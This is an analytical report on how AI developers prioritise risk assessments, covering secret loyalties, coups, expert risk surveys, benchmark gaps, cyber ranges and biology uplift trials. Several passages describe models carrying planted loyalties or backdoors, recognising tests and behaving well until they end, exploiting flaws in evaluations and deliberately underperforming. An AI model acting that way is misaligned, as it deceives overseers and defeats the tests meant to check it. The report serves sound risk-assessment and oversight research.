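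*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, points out that a deliberate loyalty has a beneficiary, which gives defenders something to look for. When misalignment arises by accident, nobody knows in advance what goals the model might have. But the list of possible beneficiaries is long, and models can sometimes recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Harmful traits can also pass between models through training data that looks harmless, so checking the data is not enough either. The paper suggests examining whether a model's internal processing gives one person special status, though researchers may find it hard to distinguish loyalty to a famous person from ordinary knowledge about them.

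### Measuring political strategy and surveillance

Evaluators could also measure the abilities a plotter would need, such as political strategy, which Shevlane and colleagues listed as a dangerous capability in 2023. To test it, evaluators might give a model a simulated crisis with rival generals, ministers and judges, ask it whom to approach and in what order, and have political scientists compare its plans with those of experienced human strategists. The results would be hard to interpret because nobody can check the plans against a real coup, and the same skill is useful to any party trying to form a coalition.

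Surveillance is easier to measure because much of it is office work. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of some 16 million. A test could use invented data to measure how many trained analysts a model can replace in reading messages and identifying protest organisers. The number of staff matters more than the accuracy of any single judgement, because a ruler who needed only a few hundred people to do the Stasi's work would depend on far fewer people who might refuse.

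Some of the relevant abilities are already on the standard list under other names. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a plotter would gain little by planting a secret loyalty in a weak model such as Claude 4 Opus, and would instead wait for one that could stage a coup, pass its loyalty on to later models, or persuade people at a superhuman level. The post estimates that passing on a loyalty requires roughly junior-level skill in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, the ability to complete a research project from start to finish, and an understanding of how people and other AI systems oversee the model.

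Tests for cyberattack and automated AI research cover most of those skills, and the best models of late 2026 probably have many of them. A developer could therefore use its existing results to decide when it needs stronger protection against hidden loyalties. It would need a new response in its framework, such as an outside audit of the training process, more than a new test.

### What developers do now

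Developers do mention power concentration in other documents. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic states that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI states that its models should not erode civic participation. These statements describe how models should behave but do not set thresholds. The EU's code of practice, which many developers have signed, lists concentration of power among the possible risks they have to consider.

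In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers shifts of power within and between nations as part of its analysis of automated AI research, so this danger is part of the reasoning behind one of the company's thresholds. The report also lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, including by undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic also considers deliberately engineered misalignment and judges that risk to be low.

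Anthropic gives two reasons for this judgement: a capable backdoor would be difficult to plant without the company detecting it, and few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophe because people act in their own interest. The second reason is fairly convincing for a saboteur who would suffer along with everyone else, but much less so for someone planning a coup, who expects to end up in charge.

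The first reason is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said six months earlier. In a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, it expected narrow backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". Its monitoring may have improved since then, and planting a loyalty that could help with a coup is harder than planting a simple backdoor. But the argument still holds only if the plotter does not control the monitoring.

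### When the developer is the threat

Developers share the public's interest in preventing biological attacks, because no AI company benefits when a terrorist uses its model, although it may benefit from finding that the model is safe to sell. But when the risk is a seizure of power, the person who orders the assessment could be the person it ought to detect. Hall notes that if the head of an AI company can change the model at will, no test of the public version will reveal this power.

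Threat models can easily overlook a developer's own chief executive. *AI Integrity* (2026) profiles four kinds of actor who might tamper with a model: states, insiders, terrorists and misaligned AI. It describes insiders as motivated by ideology, foreign recruitment or a personal grievance, and as limited to their individual access and expertise. A chief executive isn't limited in this way, because he or she can give orders to the people who control the training data, the monitors and the safety tests.

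Handing the assessment to a government solves only part of the problem. A public testing institute could check whether a model is loyal to a company's founder, but the institute might answer to a president who wants the same loyalty from AI systems. The government is also a customer, and it could legally demand a version of the model without the usual refusals. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report to the government how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI, under standards drawn up by the US standards body CAISSI. This would help against a plot inside a company, but less if the plotters ran the government receiving the reports.

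Self-assessment can still help catch a spy or a rogue engineer, whom the company's leaders have good reason to stop, and companies do sometimes publish unflattering findings. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), praised Anthropic for disclosing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His praise presumed that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers have to presume this of any self-assessment, but the presumption is hardest to justify when the worst finding would concern the people who approve the report.

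The obvious response is to divide the work among parties who are unlikely to conspire. A company might give one outside auditor access to its training records and another access to the finished model, and let both report to a legislature as well as to the executive branch. The research agenda recommends that governments buy AI from several suppliers and obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. Each added party makes a cover-up harder, but also gives another organisation access to a model that spies would like to steal, so the auditors would need strong security of their own.

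### Why access may matter more than capability

A capability test gives a model the same score whether ten people or ten million can use it. If the danger comes from one group having much better AI than everyone else, the score does not measure its main cause. Someone could become dangerous with a model that would be fairly harmless if their opponents, the courts and the newspapers all had it too.

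Audits of access fit this danger better. They would examine the company or ministry that runs the model, and could ask:

- who can use versions without safeguards, and for what purposes
- whether the logs and monitors cover executives as well as junior staff
- whether one person can change a model's training or instructions without a second person's approval
- how many agents one person can direct at a task that nobody else reviews.

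80,000 Hours recommends monitoring how AI companies use their own systems and restricting access to helpful-only models. The research agenda similarly proposes requiring verification every time someone accesses the training process, "including for executives". An auditor could check most of this from permissions, logs and interviews, without deciding whether a political plan was legitimate. A dishonest company could hide a second set of systems, so auditors would also need a way to account for the company's computing power.

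Access controls meant to reduce other risks can also make an illegitimate seizure of power easier. When a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattack, the usual response is to restrict who can use it. This makes sense for those dangers, but it leaves the strongest models with a few employees and perhaps a few officials, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues worry about. Releasing the model to everyone would distribute power more widely, but it would also spread the weapons knowledge. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this conflict and recommends sharing capabilities among multiple stakeholders while weighing the risks of wide distribution.

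As a compromise, a developer could give a restricted model, with its weapons safeguards left on, to several institutions that can check one another, such as a legislature's research service, the courts and independent security researchers. The developer would use capability tests to decide when a model was strong enough to need this arrangement, and access audits to find out whether anyone was getting around it.

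## How to compare domains when assessment effort is limited

A developer with a few weeks before a release has to decide how to divide its staff's time between assessing biological weapons and cyberattack risks, and whether to spend any on biased hiring tools or coups. People usually rank these domains by the size of the risk, but the ranking should also depend on how much an assessment would reduce it. Even an enormous risk may not justify another test if everyone already knows that the model is dangerous or if nobody would act on the result.

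Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management helps organisations allocate resources by ranking their efforts to reduce risk. That ranking can differ from a ranking of the risks themselves.

### What an assessment is worth

An assessment reduces harm only if someone makes a different decision because of it. A simple formula for its value is:

Value = (chance that the result changes a decision × harm that the change averts) ÷ cost

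The first term is easier to estimate in parts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a test reveals something the developer didn't expect, an 80% chance that managers believe the result, and a 50% chance that they then act on it. Multiplying these gives a 12% chance that the test changes a decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how each step can fail: a test can miss a capability, people can misunderstand its significance, and other priorities can override an accurate result.

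The harm a test averts is usually much smaller than the whole risk, because safeguards sometimes fail and restricting one model achieves less if a rival's model offers the same help. A test can also give a false alarm that delays a harmless model, so the developer should subtract the expected harm of false alarms from the test's benefit. The developer should also count the money and expert time the test requires, and any delay it causes to the release.

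This example applies the formula to three domains, using invented numbers. Harms are in millions of dollars so that the domains share a unit.

| Domain (invented numbers) | Total expected harm | Chance that the result changes a decision | Harm averted if it does | Cost of the test | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | $1,000m | 2% | $200m | $1m | 4 |
| Biological weapons | $600m | 20% | $300m | $5m | 12 |
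| Fraud with cloned voices | $100m | 40% | $40m | $0.5m | 32 |

In this example, cyberattack is the largest risk but ranks last for assessment. The developer has known for months that its model is good at hacking and has already restricted access, so another test would almost certainly just confirm this. The risk from fraud is a tenth as large, but nobody has assessed it yet, the test takes little effort, and the developer could easily fix any problems it found.

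The ranking depends on what the developer already knows. Before anyone had established that the model could hack, the cyber test might have had a 20% chance of changing a decision instead of 2%. It would then have been worth 40 per dollar, more than either of the others.

Ranking tests by value per dollar can also lead to a worse choice when one test is expensive and can't be done in part. A developer with $5 million that worked down the ranking would pay for the fraud test, have too little left for the biological test, and run the cyber test instead. Together these would avert an expected $20 million of harm, whereas spending the whole budget on the biological test would avert an expected $60 million.

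A more serious problem is that developers partly control the first term. A company with no threshold for a domain is unlikely to act on a bad result, so a test looks like a waste of money. The company could use this to justify ignoring the domain forever. A fairer estimate of the test's value would assume that the company had committed in advance to act on the result.

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and estimates for rare catastrophes are often little better than guesses. The formula still helps people find where they disagree. Two people who disagree about whether to test for discrimination may agree about the harm and differ only on whether a developer would change anything after a bad result. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a domain include whether a risk is severe and measurable, but not whether measuring it would change what the company does.

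### What 272 experts thought

The most detailed recent evidence on the size of the risks comes from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, held monthly from September to November 2025.

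The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination and toxic content to misaligned AI. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable in another area, such as a global collapse of democracy.

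They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
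|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

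These results don't match companies' lists very well. Weapons and cyberattacks are near the top of both, but companies leave out power centralization, which experts rank close behind. Companies also leave out inequality and unemployment.

### Why the ranking is less precise than it looks

The average severities of the top five risks differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so their order is close to meaningless. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but the intervals for all five overlap. The study supports treating these risks as a leading group but gives little reason to rank them within it.

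The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers eight of the nine abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, including cyber-offence and weapons acquisition, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI for those purposes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a model helping someone make a biological weapon could belong in either category, so a developer that added the two percentages would count some attacks twice.

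Other labels are broader or narrower than they sound. "Power centralization" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as political control, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. "False information" covers only falsehoods that a model produces or spreads inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

Comparing different kinds of harm is harder still. In the survey, the same level starts at either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which implies that one death is equivalent to $100,000. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, which implies something like $100 million per death. Relative to deaths, economic losses therefore count roughly a thousand times more in the survey than in OpenAI's framework. Someone who agreed with every forecast in the study but used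 OpenAI's implied value per death could rank unemployment and bioterrorism differently.

The equivalents for political harm are no more certain. The survey puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues suggest the equivalent might be closer to 100 million. If so, the experts' 18% for power centralization could represent more expected harm than their 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

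Different groups of experts also rated different risks, with 34 to 163 people rating each one. Specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject. Saeri and colleagues partly checked for this by asking everyone to choose three top concerns from the full list. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and power centralization (23.5%), so those two results don't depend only on specialists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a top concern but twentieth by severity.

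The experts' percentages may well be too high. If the 24 risks were independent, they would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more AI catastrophes by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates, because the risks are probably correlated and the experts never estimated the total. But the correlation would have to be very strong to make the total modest. If the experts overestimated every risk equally, the ranking would not change. The errors are probably not equal, though, because experts disagreed most about the risks with no historical record, such as misalignment and power centralization.

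The answers are also a year old. The experts finished in November 2025, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before the company concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattack. The experts might well answer differently about cyberattack now.

The largest gap for someone choosing what to assess is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask which risks people could reduce or how. The study's two scenarios provide a hint, since mitigations cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points and from power centralization by 7, even though power centralization started higher. But the researchers can't tell whether a large fall means that a risk is easy to reduce or just that it had further to fall. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the study, presents some of the experts' comments as views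 on "tractability", which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is.

Mitigation is also a much wider category than assessment. For example, governments might do a lot to address competition between developers through treaties or regulation, but no test of a model would measure that competition.

### Forecasts, risk models and scoring systems

In forecasting tournaments, people predict specific events, often with rewards for accuracy. Participants usually include "superforecasters", people with a record of good predictions, who tend to think extreme outcomes are much less likely than subject experts do. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. These are not directly comparable with their own estimates because the tournaments' threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths instead of one million.

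Forecasters' track records are an advantage, but skill at predicting elections and prices may not carry over to events that have never happened. Five years without a catastrophe would also be little evidence of whether a 0.1% forecast was accurate. Tournaments are probably more useful for nearer questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test by next June. Those forecasts would help estimate the first term in the formula, because a test with a predictable result is unlikely to change a decision.

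Quantitative risk models break a harm into steps and assign a number to each. In a hypothetical example, ten groups a year try to carry out a biological attack. Each has a 10% chance of obtaining a dangerous agent, then a 5% chance of producing enough of it, then a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one every 100 years. If an AI model doubled the chance of success at the production step, the rate would double to one every 50 years.

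Unlike a survey, this approach separates what the model adds from the danger that already existed, and it shows which step to test. Its weakness is that errors multiply, so if each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

AI researchers have mostly not estimated the probabilities in their risk models. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) maps routes to six kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattack, gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict, but deliberately focuses on the steps rather than their probabilities. Chin describes the route to a CBRN attack as a sequence in which each step leads to the next. Structural risks tend to involve feedback loops, which a simple chain of probabilities can't represent. A developer could reasonably use risk models to compare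 biological weapons with cyberattack, but should trust them less for comparing either with economic disruption.

Many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the benefit of solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that each extra dollar buys. Multiplying the three gives the benefit per extra dollar.

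Neglectedness is the most useful criterion to add, because the first few people to study a subject usually make faster progress than the next few. One new specialist doubles a team of one but adds only 5% to a team of 20. If power concentration and biology are similarly important and tractable, power concentration therefore looks like the better area for a developer's next hire.

A domain can be absent from companies' frameworks and still get plenty of attention elsewhere. Few frameworks cover discrimination, for example, but many academics and regulators work on it. A domain may also be neglected because nobody has found a good way to test it, in which case its low tractability could cancel out the advantage of assessing a neglected domain.

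This kind of scoring suits decisions that take years to show results, such as which new tests to develop, while the value-of-assessment formula suits choosing between existing tests. Nobody can say how much a test that doesn't exist would change a decision, so using only the formula would favour domains with mature tests, which is a form of measurability bias.

### How companies justify their priorities

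Few companies publish any of these kinds of reasoning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies one score for whether their frameworks justify the domains they leave out, and another for whether they prioritize the most severe and probable risks. Scores range from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest standard. The scoring was done before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

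| Company | Justifies exclusions | Prioritises severe and probable risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 25% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 75% |
| Nvidia | 10% | 50% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 50% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI did best on exclusions because it publishes its criteria, but it lost marks for not explaining which criteria the excluded domains fail. Five companies gave no justification for their exclusions. None of the twelve companies published probability or severity scores for the routes to harm it had considered, so outsiders can't check the ranking.

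Cohere's results show the limits of scoring a procedure. Cohere got the highest mark for prioritisation, because it describes assessing the likelihood and severity of harms and rates them from low to very high, but it got the lowest overall mark of any company, 8%. It leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replication because, it says, research on them lacks mature methods and clear threat models. Most companies don't give a reason for what they leave out. But immature research is a reason to be uncertain about a risk, not to think it small, and a modest study that could resolve the uncertainty might be well worth doing.

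Nvidia's own formula multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but the review found no sign that Nvidia had connected it to particular routes to harm. The review's scores reflect only what companies wrote in their frameworks, and some may do more careful work in private.

### What to do once a model has the capability

Once a developer establishes that a model has a dangerous capability, the priority should shift from testing for that capability to testing whether the safeguards work. Capability tests can show whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but once the developer has decided that it does, more tests of the same kind mostly confirm that decision.

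Cyberattack is the clearest current example, since OpenAI has already concluded that Astra reached Critical, the top level of its scale. A still higher score would not trigger anything further. A model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws without help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a "cyber range", a simulated company network for models to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

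The second feature matters because of a problem Gekker and colleagues identified in tests of vulnerability research. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw to reach hidden information, without doing any of the original research the evaluators meant to measure. Models that broke into Zero Energy had to find routes its builders had not put there.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts had spent five months building the range. The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer" (quoted in Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's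 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

Tests like this now score worse under the formula, both because they take months of expert work to build and because the answer for Astra is no longer in much doubt.

But the value of a result depends on whose decision it informs. OpenAI had already given Astra its highest rating, so the December result probably changed little there. It may have mattered more to the organisations that could be attacked. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the range, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculus for every organisation. If a hospital replaces an old system because of that warning, the result has influenced a decision, even if it changed nothing at OpenAI.

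The test also differed from a real attack. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Running the range again with an active security team would therefore be more informative than building a slightly harder network, because it would show whether defenders notice the intrusion in time to stop it, which nobody can infer from the existing results.

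For OpenAI, most of the remaining uncertainty is about safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI can suspend an account after the first few, so the refusal rate alone doesn't determine how safe the model is.

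OpenAI has begun to shift its effort accordingly. It repeats old jailbreaks against new models to check that they no longer work, and uses automated attackers to look for new ones, as OpenAI explains in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It also trains the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. Further assessments could examine:

- how long skilled attackers need to defeat all the safeguards together, which the UK institute has already measured for biological misuse
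- whether monitors notice someone who divides an attack among several conversations or accounts
- how many legitimate security researchers the safeguards block
- whether anyone could steal the model or get access to a version without safeguards.

Developers still have reasons to keep testing the capability. A model may become more dangerous when a company connects it to new tools or offers it to different users, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends taking such changes into account. Harder tests can also track how fast models are improving. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the set is still hard enough to distinguish future models.

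Capability tests are also more useful for models that nobody has examined as closely. The UK institute expects to test frontier models from other companies. If one of them broke into Zero Energy and the model's developer had not yet restricted access, that result would be much more likely to change a decision than a thirteenth success for GPT-6.2 Astra.

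## Whether ease of measurement distorts the choice

Measurability bias is the tendency to assess what is easy to test instead of what matters most. It is also called the streetlight effect, after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The bias could lead a company to track cyberattack and ignore power concentration because hacking tests already exist. Within a domain such as biology, it could lead the company to assess a model's ability to answer written questions because laboratory work is harder to test. It could also lead people to assume that an untested domain is safe.

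If two dangers are equally serious, a developer should usually start with the one it can measure. The accusation is that developers put ease of testing ahead of importance, so serious dangers go untested while lesser ones get plenty of tests.

### What public benchmarks cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count. It identifies which of the 194,955 questions in six public benchmarks are relevant to each of 22 capabilities and propensities in the EU's code of practice. A language model classified the questions, and its answers agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597. The table shows some of the results.

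| Item in the EU code | Questions | Average share of a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
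| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question can count towards several items. The three items with no questions all contribute to loss of control, which every signatory of the code must assess. The largest gaps in this count are therefore inside the standard domains.

Some of the apparent coverage is also misleading. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the questions under the code's four compulsory risks, 88% appeared to cover harmful manipulation. Nearly all of these were about hallucination or bias, and only 0.3% of the questions in the six benchmarks tested manipulation itself. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment came from philosophy exams and tested knowledge of ethical theories.

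But these six benchmarks are a poor guide to what companies test. The largest, MMLU, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects and wasn't designed to detect dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, some of which are relevant to automated AI research. They also left out SecureBio's biology tests, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used them. The study doesn't cover private tests by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research either. It is good evidence that a regulator can't rely on general public benchmarks, but it doesn't show that companies neglect cyberattack or biology.

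*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) looks at more specialised tests. It describes cyber testing as quite mature and says testing for manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position.

The early tests tend to measure something related to the danger rather than the danger itself. In OpenAI's "make-me-pay", for example, a model tries to persuade another model, not a person, to transfer money. For loss of control, Vanschoren cites METR's measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and the length agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. This measure is useful for judging what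 a model could do unsupervised, but it doesn't show whether the model would resist shutdown or whether anyone could stop it.

A category of risk can look well covered even when no benchmark tests for an important way of failing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares 40 benchmarks and finds that most categories of risk now have at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. Nine are mainly about the safety of several agents working together. But none of the 40 benchmarks checks whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long session to save space. This could matter a lot for agents that work for days at a time.

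### Whether companies track what is easy to test

Companies do not simply track the risks that are easiest to test. Few of their frameworks cover discrimination, even though the benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined contain over 56,000 questions on it, 96% of them from a single benchmark designed to detect social bias. Nearly all the frameworks cover biological weapons, for which the most direct evidence takes months of laboratory work.

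Measurability seems to matter more as a reason to exclude a severe harm than to include a minor one. OpenAI, Cohere, and Shevlane and colleagues have all treated a lack of informative tests as a reason to leave a harm out, without claiming that the harm was small. The accusation that ease of measurement distorts the choice is therefore fairly convincing for severe harms without good tests, but it doesn't explain why companies leave out discrimination, which most of them probably don't consider severe enough.

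### Written biology questions and laboratory work

Biology is the clearest example of how ease of measurement affects choices within a domain. A developer can ask every new model hundreds of written questions, and models have done very well on them. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Novices also do much better on such questions with a model's help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy across eight sets of tasks from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that virologists had scored 22.1% on questions within their own expertise. On a written test, then, a novice with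 a model could do about as well as a specialist.

The laboratory results were much less dramatic. In the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without. The models did help with some of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without, though the difference just missed statistical significance. In another task, the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

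Smaller trials of laboratory work don't settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a trial with eight participants, which found no evidence of uplift, and a trial with ten, in which the group with AI did better but was too small for a firm conclusion.

The written tests and the large laboratory trial therefore gave conflicting results. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on practical skills that people can't learn from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that this is only part of the reason. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

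In one task, participants had to join pieces of DNA together. Before starting the laboratory work, they had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. On closer examination, however, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

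The 41% figure may be too optimistic for novices, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis shows that many participants went wrong on a problem that required no laboratory skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and did much worse when participants asked poor questions. A benchmark question usually contains all the information a model needs, while a confused beginner may leave out the most important detail.

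They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Laboratory trials are more realistic than written tests, but they go out of date quickly, so a company that waits for one gets good evidence only about older models.

GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months to check whether the benchmarks are still a good guide. It says the main barrier to running more is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, not cost. That is encouraging, because developers and governments could pay for permanent teams. But trials would still be too slow to inform most individual releases.

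*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience changed how much the models helped, but they could examine this for only one task, and most of their participants had little experience. GovAI expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to design, which could lead researchers to keep studying novices even if trained users become the greater danger.

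Some tests fall between written questions and laboratory trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI designed them to measure how useful a model is to scientists, but a novice would also need help interpreting failed experiments and ambiguous images. Such tests could predict laboratory uplift better than exam questions do, but confirming this would require comparing their results with those of a trial.

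### What a good score can hide

Even within a domain that companies test, a good score may be a poor measure of the danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% tested only for known risks in predetermined ways, such as using a fixed set of prompts to get around a model's refusals. Only two looked for entirely unforeseen problems. Most benchmarks reported a simple pass rate, and only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms.

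One of their examples shows why pass rates can mislead. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it was about seven times as likely to answer a request for sexual content. Those requests were also about 119 times as common in a sample of real conversations. Together, these figures suggest that the model would answer requests for sexual content roughly 800 times as often, which the refusal rates alone don't show. The calculation still leaves out how much harm each answer does, which could easily reverse the order of importance.

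The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues more broadly that benchmarks fail to capture the risks of using AI in new domains and for novel tasks. A company therefore learns little about untested domains even if its model passes every test.

It is hard to know how often people make this mistake. Prandi et al. and Yu et al. both warn about false confidence, but they studied benchmarks, not the managers and regulators who read the results. The mistake is plausible, particularly when a company's long safety report has no section on what it left out.

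### Why companies want a measurement first

Companies have good reasons to want a reliable test before they commit to a threshold. If a company promised to stop development when a model became "a serious threat to democracy", nobody could show that it had broken its promise, and its managers would be tempted to interpret the words in whatever way allowed the release. Anthropic has had trouble deciding whether its models have crossed its threshold for AI research, which is a much more concrete domain.

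A poor test can also do harm. Prandi and colleagues found 9,502 questions that seemed to cover a model's ability to handle images, sound and other media. Most only described these media in words, so a model could pass thousands of "multimodal" questions without being shown a picture. Similarly, a company might ask a model whether it supports democracy and claim to have assessed the risk of a coup. Vanschoren adds that, without standard procedures, developers may be able to manipulate their results or make a model deliberately underperform.

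These are strong arguments against thresholds that nobody can check and against trusting weak tests, but much weaker ones for ignoring a domain, because a company can investigate a risk before it is ready to promise to stop. A company can also make a checkable commitment, such as one about who may change a model's training, without testing the model.

### How a domain can stay untested

Requiring a good test before tracking a domain can become circular. Companies have most reason to build tests for the domains they track, because those results lead to decisions. If they track only domains they can already measure, they have little reason to build tests for the others. A serious danger can then stay off the list indefinitely, even if each decision looks reasonable.

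Developers and researchers have sometimes chosen a risk because it worried them and developed the tests afterwards. Anthropic did this with biology, and ARC Evals did it with autonomous replication. Outside researchers have since done the same for power concentration, by testing whether models help with attempts to seize power.

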